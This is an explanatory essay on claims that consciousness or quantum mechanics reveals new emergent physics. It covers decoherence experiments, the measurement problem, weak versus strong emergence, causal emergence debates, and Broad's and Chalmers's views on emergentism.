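# Claims that consciousness or quantum mechanics reveals new emergent physics

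## What quantum mechanics says and what "emergence" means

Some philosophers and physicists hold that consciousness is a new feature of nature, with laws or causal powers that do not follow from the physics of the brain's particles. Others hold that quantum mechanics, the theory physicists use for atoms, light and everything built from them, depends on the mind, or that the mind depends on it. Both ideas are about a century old, and popular books often merge them into the claim that physics has discovered that mind shapes matter. No experiment has yet shown that it does. Some versions make predictions that experimenters can check, and others make none. Telling them apart requires some basic quantum physics and a clear definition of "emergence".

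### One particle, two paths

Nearly all the physics needed here appears in a single experiment. A source sends particles, one at a time, towards a barrier with two narrow slits, and a screen behind the barrier marks where each one lands. Every particle makes one small spot. After many thousands of particles, the spots form light and dark bands, called an interference pattern because water waves passing through two gaps in a harbour wall make the same kind of pattern. The bands do not come from particles jostling one another, since Geoffrey Taylor produced them in 1909 with light so dim that there was usually only one photon, or particle of light, in the apparatus at a time. The exposure took three months, as Starke, Maziero and colleagues recount in *Bohr's complementarity* (2026).

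Physicists account for the bands with a wave function, the mathematical state of the system. For each place where the particle might land, the wave function supplies a number called an amplitude. Amplitudes can be positive or negative (strictly, they are complex numbers), and the probability of finding the particle at a place is the square of the amplitude's size. This is the Born rule. With both slits open the wave function is a superposition, a combination of the state for slit 1 and the state for slit 2, and the two amplitudes add before the squaring:

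P = |ψ₁ + ψ₂|² = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + interference term

Suppose each slit alone would contribute an amplitude of size 1 at some point on the screen, ignoring overall scaling. If the two amplitudes have the same sign, they add to 2, and the probability is 2² = 4. If they have opposite signs, they cancel and no particle lands there, even though some would with either slit open alone. If each particle simply took one slit and we didn't know which, the probabilities would add to 1 + 1 = 2 in both cases. So something must depend on both slits at once, even when only one particle is in flight.

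Between measurements, the wave function changes according to the Schrödinger equation. Given the current state and the forces at work, the equation fixes the state at every later time, with no element of chance. The equation is also linear. If state A turns into A′ and state B into B′, a superposition of A and B turns into the same superposition of A′ and B′, so neither alternative drops out.

Nothing in the equation restricts it to very small things. In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) sent clumps of sodium, many of them with more than 7,000 atoms, through three gratings made of laser light and found bands. Clumps on ordinary trajectories could also have made bands in that apparatus, so the team varied the laser power of the middle grating and tracked how the contrast changed. The changes matched the quantum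 calculation but not the classical one. Each clump was about 8 nanometres across, and its position was in a superposition spread over more than ten times that distance.

### What counts as an observation

Put a detector at the slits and the bands disappear. Popular accounts often conclude that the particle somehow responds to being watched, but the equation already covers the case. Suppose the detector ends up in state E₁ if the particle takes slit 1 and in state E₂ if it takes slit 2. By linearity, a particle in a superposition of both leaves the pair in the joint state

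(slit 1 and E₁) + (slit 2 and E₂)

Nobody can write this as one state for the particle and a separate state for the detector. The two are entangled. Schlosshauer (2019), in *Quantum Decoherence*, works out what the screen then shows, and the only change is an extra factor on the interference term:

P = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + (interference term × overlap of E₁ and E₂)

The overlap measures how alike the two detector states are. If they are identical, its size is 1, the detector holds no information about the path, and the bands survive in full. If a further measurement could tell E₁ from E₂ with certainty, the overlap is 0 and the bands disappear. Between these extremes, the bands are fainter when the overlap is smaller. The mathematics has no term for a person, and the bands fade even if nobody reads the detector, as long as it holds information about the path that somebody could in principle extract.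 The word "observable" can mislead here, because in quantum mechanics it means any measurable quantity and implies no conscious observer, as McKeever and Nazir stress in *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026).

Experimenters have since shrunk the observer to a single atom. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tunable Einstein-Bohr recoiling-slit gedankenexperiment at the quantum limit*, held one rubidium atom in a focused laser beam and cooled it until it had almost no motion beyond the minimum that quantum mechanics requires. A photon scattering off the atom went up or down and knocked the atom the opposite way, so the atom's recoil was the path record. How good a record it was depended on the spread in the atom's momentum before the kick. With a wide spread, an upward kick and a downward kick leave the atom in nearly the same state. The predicted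 contrast is

V = e^(−2η²), where η is the photon's momentum divided by twice the atom's momentum spread

The team tightened the laser trap, which widened the atom's momentum spread from 0.78 to 1.60 times the photon's momentum. That should raise the contrast from about 44 per cent to about 82 per cent. The measurements followed the predicted curve but were slightly low because the atom was still a little warm.

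Wolfgang Ketterle's group at MIT found the same trade-off using more than 10,000 single atoms as slits. They then switched off the laser holding the atoms and measured within a millionth of a second, while the atoms floated free. MIT News' *Famous double-slit experiment holds up when stripped to its quantum essentials* reports that the result was the same, which suggests that the trade-off comes from the correlation between photon and atom rather than from how the atoms were held.

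The record can form outside a detector. In *Decoherence of matter waves by thermal emission of radiation*, Hackermüller, Hornberger and colleagues (2004) used a laser to heat 70-atom carbon molecules before sending them through a set of gratings. Hot molecules glow, and a photon of visible light has a short enough wavelength to reveal, in principle, which path its molecule was on. The contrast of the interference bands was 47 per cent without heating, 29 per cent at 3 watts of laser power, 7 per cent at 6 watts and zero at 10.5 watts. One or two photons per molecule were enough to halve the contrast, even though the light went into the walls of the apparatus and nobody collected it.

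### Decoherence and the single result

Physicists use the term decoherence for this loss of visible interference through entanglement with the surroundings. Stray gas can cause it, just as light can. *Experimental decoherence in molecule interferometry* (Arndt, Gerlich and Hornberger, 2021) describes a similar experiment in which the contrast fell from 42 to 34 per cent when the experimenters let in argon up to about half a billionth of atmospheric pressure. A chair in a warm room meets vastly more gas and light. Its entanglement with the air spreads through so many particles, so fast, that no one could undo it in practice, which is why nobody sees chairs interfere.

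Decoherence does not by itself select one result, however. If the two-slit experiment follows the Schrödinger equation alone, the particle becomes entangled with the detector, the detector with the air, and the air with the experimenter's eyes and brain. At each stage, linearity keeps both alternatives. The bands disappear because each alternative now has its own distinct surroundings, but the complete state still contains both "the detector shows 1" and "the detector shows 2", although the experimenter sees only one of them.

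Textbooks bridge the gap by adding a rule called collapse. When a measurement gives a result, the physicist replaces the superposition with the state belonging to that result, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result. This works extremely well in practice, but the collapse rule does not specify which physical interactions count as measurements, or why the Schrödinger equation should stop applying to a detector that is itself made of atoms. This is the measurement problem. McKeever and Nazir divide it into four questions and think decoherence goes a long way toward answering three of them: why results come as definite values of quantities such as position, why interference is invisible at large scales, and why different observers agree. The remaining question is why a single outcome happens at all. Arndt and colleagues, whose experiments support decoherence theory, agree that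 the theory contains no collapse and cannot explain why a pointer ends up at one place on the dial instead of another.

Here John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner's suggestion that the mind has a part in collapse found its opening. The rubidium and carbon experiments do not close it. They establish what destroys interference, and someone who believes that only a conscious mind can complete a measurement can accept every number in them. What such a person cannot say is that physics leaves no alternative, because at least three accounts fill the gap and give consciousness no special role:

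- In the many-worlds interpretation collapse never happens, and both results occur in branches that no longer interfere, each with its own copy of the experimenter.
- In pilot-wave theory the particle always has a definite position and goes through one slit, steered by a real wave that goes through both.
- In objective-collapse theories superpositions break down at random without anyone's help, in the best-known version about once every 10¹⁶ seconds for a single particle but some ten million times a second for an object of 10²³ particles.

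Physicists have not settled on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers in 2025, and Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 15 per cent preferred many worlds, 7 per cent the pilot wave and 4 per cent objective collapse. The largest group, 36 per cent, chose the Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views descended from Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg that uses the collapse rule without explaining it. Even in this interpretation, a piece of apparatus ordinarily does the measuring. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was actually correct.

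### Weak and strong emergence

People use "emergence" loosely, sometimes to the point of mystique, as Rizi complains in *What is emergence, after all?* (2025). Broadly, a property is emergent if a system of many parts has it but the parts do not. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder gives the example of electrical conductivity in *What is emergence?* (2020), a post on her blog Backreaction. A copper wire has a conductivity, but a single electron does not. Yet one could in principle use the properties of electrons and nuclei to calculate how they form atoms, then a metal, and then how well the metal conducts. This is an example of weak emergence, in which large-scale behaviour follows from the parts and their laws, however hard it is to derive.

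A reader told Hossenfelder that nobody had an accepted theory of high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures. She replied that nobody can do the computation, which is not evidence that particle physics breaks down inside these materials.

A property or power of a whole is strongly emergent if it does not follow, even in principle, from the parts and their laws. Backreaction gives no real example because Hossenfelder thinks there are none, so this one is imaginary. A computer tracks every particle in a woman's brain and arm, using perfect data and the complete laws for those particles. It makes no calculation errors and predicts that her hand will stay on a hot pan, but she pulls it away because it hurts. Her pain would then have a power that does not follow from the particles and their laws.

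Hossenfelder argues that any strong emergence must conflict with the standard model, the accepted theory of the known particles. She is plainly right in the hot pan example, where the particles in the arm move differently from the way the theory predicts. Her argument is weaker against a strongly emergent property that doesn't affect how particles move. A philosopher can maintain that the computer would predict every movement of the hand correctly but leave out the fact that it hurt, and no measurement contradicts this. A serious drawback is that the pain then has no effects, a view called epiphenomenalism.

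### Why experience seems hard to derive

Anyone who takes that position seriously does so because of what the philosopher David Chalmers, in 1995, named the hard problem of consciousness. Once we have shown how electrons carry a current through a metal, nothing about conductivity is left to explain. Much of what brains do, such as telling red from green, storing a memory or saying "ouch", looks open to the same treatment, because physics is good at explaining what systems do. But it seems that someone could describe all of this activity, down to the last ion, and still ask why it feels like anything to be the system, because no description of charges and motions appears to entail an experience such as the taste of coffee.

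Philosophers disagree about whether this reflects a gap in nature or only in present understanding. Sceptics point out that many biologists once thought life could never come from chemistry. Chalmers answers that the puzzle about life was always about functions such as growth and reproduction, and that experience is not obviously a function. He argues that quantum explanations face the same problem as other physical explanations, because it is no clearer why a superposition in neurons should come with experience than why electrical activity should.

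### Four claims that often run together

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate four claims that enthusiasts, and some critics, treat as a package:

- (a) Consciousness has causal powers beyond those of the brain's parts.
- (b) Consciousness collapses the wave function.
- (c) Quantum effects in the brain matter for the mind.
- (d) Quantum physics shows that mind is fundamental, a basic ingredient of the world.

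Extra causal powers do not need quantum mechanics. If the brain were made only of particles governed by Newton's laws, a pain that moved the hand in violation of those laws would be just as strongly emergent. If consciousness collapses wave functions, the mind does act on matter, but it acts wherever the observed measurement is, which may be a screen on the far side of a laboratory. Conscious collapse would not make mind fundamental either, because minds that collapse wave functions could still have appeared late in the universe's history, produced by brains under some further law. Philosophers had also defended the idea that mind is fundamental for centuries before quantum mechanics.

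An observer in quantum mechanics need not be conscious. A rubidium atom in a laser trap can have every effect on the interference pattern that an "observer" is required to have. This refutes the popular argument that consciousness shapes reality and mind must be fundamental because measurement affects the result, measurement is observation, and observers are conscious.

The claim about quantum effects in the brain differs from the others because it could be true without new physics. In one sense it is trivially true, since brains depend on chemistry and chemistry is quantum mechanical. The more interesting version is that superposition or entanglement lasts long enough in neurons to change what they do, which depends on how quickly decoherence occurs in warm, wet tissue. If it does last that long, neurons would still be obeying the same Schrödinger equation that engineers already use to design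 computer chips. This would be a remarkable discovery about neurons, but it would bring us no closer to solving the measurement problem or the hard problem. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory of consciousness does require new physics, a law by which gravity causes collapse, but finding long-lived superpositions in neurons would not establish that law.

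## How one system can be described at several levels

The electrons and nuclei in a copper wire determine its conductivity, which is why conductivity counts as weakly emergent. They also determine the combined speed of every seventh electron, which has no known use in physics. So weak emergence alone doesn't make a large-scale quantity useful to science. The quantity must also appear in a rule that works without the microscopic details.

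### A gas and its two descriptions

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A full classical description lists a position and a velocity for each of them, some 1.5 × 10²³ numbers in all, and the laws of motion determine how those numbers change. An engineer describes the same air by its volume, pressure and temperature. Temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and pressure is the force of their impacts on each unit of wall area. In a dilute gas these quantities obey a simple law:

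PV = NkT

Here N is the number of molecules and k is a constant of nature. If a piston halves the volume and the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles, no matter which molecules hit the wall.

The step from the long list to the few numbers is a coarse-graining, a rule that assigns many detailed states to one less detailed state. To see when such a step is legitimate, imagine an insulated box with a thin metal wall across the middle and equal amounts of air on each side, one at 20 °C and the other at 40 °C. One way to predict the temperatures a day later is to follow every molecule for a day and then take averages. The other is to take averages now and apply the ordinary law of heat flow. Both routes should end at about 30 °C on each side. If x is the detailed state, C the coarse-graining, E the detailed evolution and F the large-scale evolution, the condition is

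C(E(x)) = F(C(x))

In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), the physicist Sean Carroll and his student Achyuth Parola build their account of emergence on the condition that coarse-graining a system and then evolving it must give the same result as evolving it and then coarse-graining. The coarse-graining map C has to stay fixed over time, because anyone free to regroup the states afterwards could make any rule fit. Carroll and Parola also allow the match to be approximate and to hold only in a limited domain. A few arrangements of molecules would make heat flow from the cold side to the hot side, but they are such a tiny fraction of the possibilities that we don't expect to see one in practice. Having few molecules is a larger source of error. Rizi puts the uncertainty in a gas's temperature at about one part in √N, which is 10 per cent for a hundred molecules and less than one part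 in a hundred billion for the litre of air.

Most ways of discarding information about a system leave too little to predict what it will do. But we can predict the Earth's path from six numbers, the position and momentum of its centre of mass, if we know the same about the Sun and the other planets. If we keep the Earth's position but discard its momentum, the prediction fails.

A coarse description can also meet the condition trivially. Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that lumping every detailed state into a single one is consistent, since "the gas is in some state or other" is always true. They therefore require the coarse description to improve on the detailed one in some named respect, and they accept that the result depends on both the grouping and the respect chosen. Merging a network of 450 nodes into nine communities raised three different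 measures of how tightly connected it was in one of their examples, but lowered all three in another.

### Carroll and Parola's classification

Writers on emergence often define it as behaviour that is novel or surprising. Carroll and Parola object that what surprises one physicist may not surprise another, so they classify cases by the relation between the lower-level and higher-level descriptions of a system.

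| Type | Relation between the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The coarse-graining meets the condition, and the detailed theory need not divide into parts | Newtonian particles from a quantum wave function |
| 1a, direct | Each large part consists of particular small parts, and a short formula connects them | Pressure and temperature from molecules |
| 1b, incompressible | The same, but only a long list connects them | Gliders in the Game of Life |
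| 2, nonlocal | Large-scale quantities depend on widely scattered parts | A mental state, or a treaty between countries |
| 3, augmented | The large-scale theory has extra variables that the parts do not fix | Consciousness, if it is strongly emergent |

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and a glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. Defining a glider more or less requires listing its cells, whereas temperature can be defined in one line as an average. Carroll and Parola suggest that this mathematical difference in length accounts for much of what people mean when they call emergent behaviour unexpected.

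Types 0 to 2 are all forms of weak emergence, because the detailed state settles everything at the higher level. Yet nonlocal emergence leaves room for something odd. Carroll and Parola write the law for a single particle roughly as follows:

next state = own motion + influence of neighbours + σ × extra influence

The factor σ depends on the arrangement of the whole system. It might be zero in a particle collider and nonzero only when atoms form a brain. If the extra influence depends only on other particles, the emergence is nonlocal, and physicists have missed a term in the particles' law. If it also depends on a variable that the particles don't determine, the emergence is augmented. The woman who pulls her hand off the hot pan, contrary to the computer's prediction, could be an example of either, and we couldn't tell which by watching her hand. Carroll and Parola find no reason in physics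 to expect any such term. A pain that has no effects doesn't fit easily into the table, because they define the extra variables partly by how those variables affect motion.

### Four states, two levels

The consistency condition is easy to check in a very small system with four states that updates once per clock tick. If the system is in state 1, 2 or 3, its next state is 1, 2 or 3, with a probability of one third each. If it is in state 4, it always stays there.

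Suppose we group states 1, 2 and 3 together as A and call state 4 B. The large-scale rule is that A stays A and B stays B. If the system starts in state 2, it evolves to 1, 2 or 3, all of which belong to A. If we instead group first, the system starts in A, and the large-scale rule also gives A. The two orders agree for every starting state, so the large-scale behaviour is exactly deterministic even though the detailed behaviour is random.

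A different grouping, with states 1 and 2 combined as C and states 3 and 4 combined as D, fails. The system has a two-thirds chance of moving to C at the next tick if it is in state 3, but no chance if it is in state 4. No rule stated in terms of C and D alone can be right for both, even though this grouping also reduces the same four small states to two large ones.

### Hoel's causal emergence

In *When the map is better than the territory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016) uses this same four-state system to argue that the higher level can be causally stronger than the lower one, which he calls causal emergence. He measures causal strength by "effective information", which is how much, on average, an experimenter learns about the system's next state by setting its present state, if they set every available state equally often. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer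 to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

EI = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty once the present state is known

For the detailed description, the experimenter sets each of the four states a quarter of the time. One tick later all four are again equally likely, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that the system began in state 4 removes all of it. Knowing that it began in 1, 2 or 3 still leaves three equally likely results, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Hence

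EI(detailed) = 2 − (¾ × 1.585 + ¼ × 0) ≈ 0.81 bits

For the grouped description, the experimenter sets A half the time and B half the time. The next state is then A or B with equal probability, 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the present state removes it entirely:

EI(grouped) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Hoel compares the gain to an error-correcting code. If a noisy line scrambles three of its four symbols, a sender does better to treat those three as one. This leaves fewer symbols, but the receiver can trust each one. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* gives his example from the brain. If six of ten neurons in one group fire, about six in a second group will fire too, although which six is close to random. The count therefore predicts the next count far better than the exact pattern predicts the next pattern. Hoel offers this as an answer to the exclusion argument,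 which holds that causes at the lowest level leave nothing for higher levels to cause.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objected that the whole effect comes from changing the experiment between the two calculations. Setting the four detailed states equally often puts the system in A three-quarters of the time, while the grouped calculation puts it there only half the time. The advantage disappears if both calculations use the same proportions. With A at three-quarters, both descriptions yield 0.81 bits. With A at one half, divided equally among states 1, 2 and 3, both yield 1 bit. More generally, if the two sets of interventions match, the grouped description can never carry more information than the detailed one, because the detailed state determines the grouped one.

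Hoel replies that each level needs its own experiment. To find out what a light switch does, people compare "up" with "down", without weighting the two positions by the number of atomic arrangements that count as each. Jansma and Hoel liken this to a randomised controlled trial run separately at every scale in *Engineering Emergence* (2025). This is a fair description of good experimental practice, but a weaker defence of the idea that the higher level has causal power that the lower level lacks, since whoever sets A must do it by putting the system into 1, 2 or 3. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst makes much the same point in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020). He thinks Hoel has found a way to identify the more informative description, and that only our description of the system has changed. Another difficulty is that Hoel also groups states that behave differently from one another.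 *Causal Emergence* (2022) argues that an instruction to set the large-scale variable is then ambiguous, because the effect depends on how the experimenter carries it out.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revised the theory to address two problems. The old version depended on setting all states equally often, and it selected a single scale and ignored the rest, sometimes including the lowest. The new version scores each scale by how reliably causes produce their effects and how distinct those effects are, then counts what each scale adds to the scales below it. Hoel reports that gains can now appear even when the interventions match. In the four-state system, with the matched settings from Aaronson's objection, the information-based score rises from 0.41 for the four-state description to 0.81 for the two-state one. Both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, but the score divides this by the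 most that the given number of states could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.

Such scores can still help in choosing a description. Even a system with eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, most of them useless. In a five-state test system, Jansma and Hoel's method identified five of the 52 possible groupings as contributing something, and the one that contributed most was the one a person would have chosen. So far the method has handled systems of up to 40 states whose transition probabilities the researchers already knew, and these are far simpler than a brain.

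Causal emergence also vanishes if every detailed state leads with certainty to its own unique successor, because no grouping can improve on that. An isolated quantum system that follows the Schrödinger equation meets this condition, and physicists often say that "noise" is just a name for whatever a model leaves out. Hoel answers that the condition would hold only for a closed model of the entire universe, with nobody outside to intervene on it. That may well be right about the models scientists actually use, but then some or all of the noise that gives the higher level its advantage comes from where the modeller drew the boundary, and such noise is poor evidence for a new causal power in nature.

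### Why different materials share the same laws

Heat a fridge magnet to around 450 °C and its magnetism fades to nothing. Heat water in a strong sealed vessel to 374 °C, its critical temperature, and the difference in density between liquid and vapour fades to nothing too. In many magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis, the magnetisation M just below the critical temperature T_c follows the law

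M ∝ (T_c − T)^β, with β ≈ 0.33

The density difference in the fluid follows the same law with the same exponent. Physicists call this universality, and at first it seems to be evidence for a law that is independent of the atoms.

Simple arithmetic shows how such agreement can arise. Adding two independent random numbers from any distribution centred on zero with a moderate spread, then dividing by √2, gives a number of the same typical size. But any lopsidedness in the distribution shrinks to 71 per cent of its old value, and any excess of extreme values halves. After ten rounds, which combine 1,024 numbers, 3 per cent of the lopsidedness and 0.1 per cent of the excess remain. Repeating the procedure removes the differences between dice, coins and measurement errors, so they all end up with the same bell curve.

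Renormalisation treats a material in a similar way. In a scheme that Leo Kadanoff proposed in 1966, the physicist divides a grid of atomic magnets into small blocks, replaces each block with one average magnet, and works out how strongly the blocks influence one another. The blocks then form a new grid, and the physicist repeats the procedure. With each round, most details of the original forces matter less, but a few features survive, chiefly the number of dimensions, the range of the forces and the symmetry between up and down. A fluid near its critical point has the same features, with "denser" and "thinner" in place of up and down, so it has the same exponent. The critical temperatures are not universal, because they depend on the atoms.

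Universality explains why the same large-scale law can hold for systems made of different things, and this explanation uses small-scale physics at every step. So if a psychological law held equally well for brains built in very different ways, that alone would not be evidence that minds obey new fundamental laws.

### New concepts without new fundamental laws

People who believe in such laws often cite the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 article *More Is Different*. In a 2024 podcast episode on emergence, Carroll complains that many of them seem to have read only the title. Anderson accepted that everything in a superconductor obeys the laws of its particles, but he denied that a physicist could start from those laws and construct superconductivity, let alone biology. He argued that each new scale needs its own concepts and research. Some later physicists, including Robert Laughlin, George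 Ellis and Barbara Drossel, have gone further.

Sound in a crystal is a good example of Anderson's point. Picture a row of atoms of mass m, a distance a apart, with the electrical forces between neighbours acting like springs of stiffness K. Push one atom and the disturbance travels down the row. Newton's laws give the frequency of a wave with wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength):

ω = 2√(K/m) × |sin(ka/2)|

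For waves much longer than the spacing, this reduces to ordinary sound with a speed of a√(K/m). In quantum mechanics, each vibration can gain or lose energy only in steps of ħω, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. One step is called a phonon, or quantum of sound. Phonons carry energy through the crystal and scatter off one another. Experimenters detect them by firing neutrons at a crystal and measuring how much energy the neutrons gain or lose. Phonons also explain why a crystal's heat capacity drops steeply near absolute zero.

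A single isolated atom has no phonons, and someone who had studied only isolated atoms would have no use for the word. But the derivation used only atoms, the forces between them and standard quantum mechanics. According to the formula, the simple picture of sound stops being accurate when the waves are only a few atoms long, because their speed starts to depend on wavelength.

### What would refute a claim about levels

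A higher-level description fails if its predictions are wrong inside the domain its supporters claim for it, or if they depend on details it leaves out. The description of the four-state system in terms of A and B would fail in the second way if only state 3 had a 10 per cent chance of jumping to state 4. A would then have a 10 per cent chance of becoming B from state 3 but no chance from state 1 or 2, so A would no longer have a rule of its own. If all three states had the same 10 per cent chance, the grouping would still work, with the new rule "A becomes B 10 per cent of the time".

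In 1950 Erwin Hahn found a real case in which a high-level description leaves out something needed to predict what a system will do. A radio pulse can make the nuclei in a sample, which behave like tiny magnets, swing round together in a magnetic field. Because they turn at slightly different rates, they soon fan out, and the signal from their combined magnetism dies away. A second pulse puts the faster nuclei behind the slower ones, and as they catch up, the signal briefly returns as an echo. A sample whose nuclei point in truly random directions also has zero combined magnetism, but it gives no echo. To predict the difference, the description needs another variable that tracks how the nuclei fanned out.

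The same test applies to words such as "thirst". Suppose a neuroscientist defines thirst as a certain set of brain states and predicts that an animal in any of them will drink if water is nearby. If some of those states lead to drinking and others don't, depending on neurons the definition ignores, then the definition is too coarse. The failed prediction would not be evidence of strong emergence. It would count against the laws of the particles only if a correct calculation from the complete detailed state also got the animal's movements wrong, and nobody can carry out that calculation for a brain.

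## Can a whole act on its own parts? Strong emergence and the exclusion argument

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) worked out what it would mean for a whole to behave in ways that nobody could deduce from its parts. He thought the debate about life had overlooked this possibility. Mechanists held that a living body is a complicated chemical machine, while vitalists such as Hans Driesch held that it contains an extra ingredient, an "entelechy", which dead matter lacks. Broad pointed out that a body might contain only ordinary chemicals and still behave in ways that no study of those chemicals outside living bodies would reveal.

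His definition starts with a whole made of parts A, B and C in some relation R. A property of the whole is emergent if every whole of that kind has it, but nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C on their own and in other kinds of whole. The behaviour of a clock is not emergent, because someone who has never seen a clock can work out what it will do from its construction and the general rules for springs and wheels. The properties of silver chloride seemed emergent in 1925, because a chemist could study silver, chlorine and their other compounds for a lifetime and still have to make some silver chloride to find out what it was like.

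Broad accepted that the parts of silver chloride determine its properties, since silver and chlorine combined in that way always give the same result. But the connection seemed to be a separate law, which chemists could discover only by examining silver chloride. He called such a law "trans-ordinal" because it links one order of complexity to the next.

He also saw that every deduction about a whole needs a rule for combining its parts. If each of two taps delivers ten litres a minute, it doesn't follow logically that together they deliver twenty, since they may share a pipe. Physicists had found one rule for combining forces that worked in every system they tried, but chemists had found nothing comparable. Broad admitted that he had no conclusive example of emergence, and he thought it very probable that all atoms consist of positive and negative particles. If those particles obeyed a single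 rule of combination, the behaviour of chemical compounds could be deduced from their parts, as a clock's can.

### How chemistry stopped being an example

Erwin Schrödinger published his equation in 1926, and the next year Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to explain why two hydrogen atoms stick together. They started with two nuclei, A and B, and two electrons in the superposition

(electron 1 near A, electron 2 near B) + (electron 1 near B, electron 2 near A)

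As in the two-slit experiment, the sum has an interference term. This term makes the electron charge midway between the nuclei, at their distance in a real hydrogen molecule, about 12 per cent greater than it would be if two unaltered atoms overlapped. The negative charge attracts both positive nuclei and helps hold them together. The calculation gives about two-thirds of the measured energy needed to pull the molecule apart. Later calculations with more flexible wave functions agree with experiment to better than one part in a million. They use the same equation and essentially the same electrical forces that physicists had tested on single atoms, with no special law for hydrogen molecules.

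In an influential 1992 paper, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that this kind of success ended British emergentism, the tradition that ran from John Stuart Mill through Samuel Alexander and C. Lloyd Morgan to Broad. On his reading, the emergentists believed in forces that appear only when particles are arranged in certain ways. He considered this a coherent idea that turned out to be false.

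Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (2025), think McLaughlin has the history wrong. They searched the literature of the period and found nobody who treated quantum mechanics as a serious problem for emergentism, and many who thought it helped. In 1933 Niels Bohr wrote that biology had to take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. Hilbert and Sartenaer blame emergentism's decline on philosophers, who objected from the mid-1920s that emergent properties could not both depend on the parts of a whole and be independent of them.

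Some of that criticism was unfair to Broad. Critics often objected that he had no reason to treat the laws of motion differently from those of chemistry, since we learn both from experience. But Broad had said himself that we learn both from experience. He was contrasting a general rule, which carries over to new cases, with a law that holds for only one substance.

Hilbert and Sartenaer make a good case about why people lost interest, but they set aside whether the emergentists were right. For chemistry, the hydrogen calculation matters even if few philosophers noticed it at the time, because it supplied the general rule that Broad said was missing. Silver chloride, with 64 electrons for each pair of atoms, needs rougher approximations, but the rule is the same. A few philosophers of chemistry still defend the emergence of molecular structure, partly because the usual calculations fix the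 positions of the nuclei in advance instead of deriving them. How definite shapes arise from a wave function is a real question, but it falls far short of Broad's idea that each compound has its own separate law.

### Consciousness as the one remaining case

Broad had another example, which quantum chemistry did not affect. He imagined a mathematical archangel who could see atoms as easily as we see haystacks and make any calculation. If mechanism were true of chemistry, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that ammonia dissolves in water, and that it causes certain changes in the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But Broad thought the archangel could not deduce what ammonia smells like, or even that it has a smell, without having smelled it or heard about it from somebody who had.

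David Chalmers, who named the hard problem, defends a modern version of this view. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), a workshop paper that preceded his 2006 chapter *Strong and weak emergence*, he holds that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a being with unlimited powers of calculation, given all the facts about physics and consciousness, could work out everything else, including biology and economics.

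He gives two reasons for the exception. The first, which resembles the ammonia example, is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. The second is that we can coherently describe a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experience. If such a world is possible, the physical facts don't entail the facts about experience.

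Chalmers nevertheless expects a perfect duplicate of your brain to have the same experiences as you. He concludes that physical states determine experiences through separate basic laws, which he calls psychophysical laws. Broad similarly thought that a special law connected silver and chlorine to silver chloride.

Critics usually accept that we can't make the deduction but deny that this reveals a missing ingredient. They say the scientist who finally sees red gains a new way of thinking about a brain state she already knew under another description. They add that a world we can describe without contradiction may still be impossible, since people could once coherently describe a world in which water was not H₂O. Chalmers can answer that the water case is different because we can deduce from the behavior of H₂O molecules that something clear and drinkable fills the lakes, but we can't similarly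 deduce the look of red from neurons. A critic who identifies red experiences with brain states therefore has to accept an identity that nobody can derive, while Chalmers has to accept new basic laws. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the dispute.

Chalmers also distinguishes two meanings of "strong emergence". An emergent quality is a new kind of property, such as the smell of ammonia. Emergent behaviour occurs when particles in a special arrangement stop doing what their ordinary laws predict. Either could exist without the other. If experience is a new quality that doesn't change how any particle behaves, epiphenomenalism is true, but if it also changes what neurons do, there is strong downward causation. Chalmers is confident that there are emergent qualities but undecided about emergent behaviour, which he thinks is most likely to be found in quantum measurement if it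 exists at all.

### When "emergence" explains nothing

Nobody has yet written down a psychophysical law that tells us which brain states go with which experiences, so it is fair to ask what we learn from calling consciousness emergent. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks we usually learn nothing. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he complains that people call intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" as if this explained it, although it lets them predict nothing new about minds. He suggests replacing "emergent" with "magic" to see whether the sentence conveys any less. He accepts saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows. For example, chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, and physicists can write down the equations.

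The word "emergent" can classify a phenomenon without explaining it. When biologists call the order of an ant colony emergent, they usually mean that it comes from many ants following local rules, with no ant in charge. This claim is substantive because it could be false and because it gives researchers a reason to look for the local rules. Broad's definition was also substantive. If the properties of silver chloride were emergent in his sense, no general rule could ever predict them from its parts. Broad left open whether they were, and quantum mechanics later supplied such a rule.

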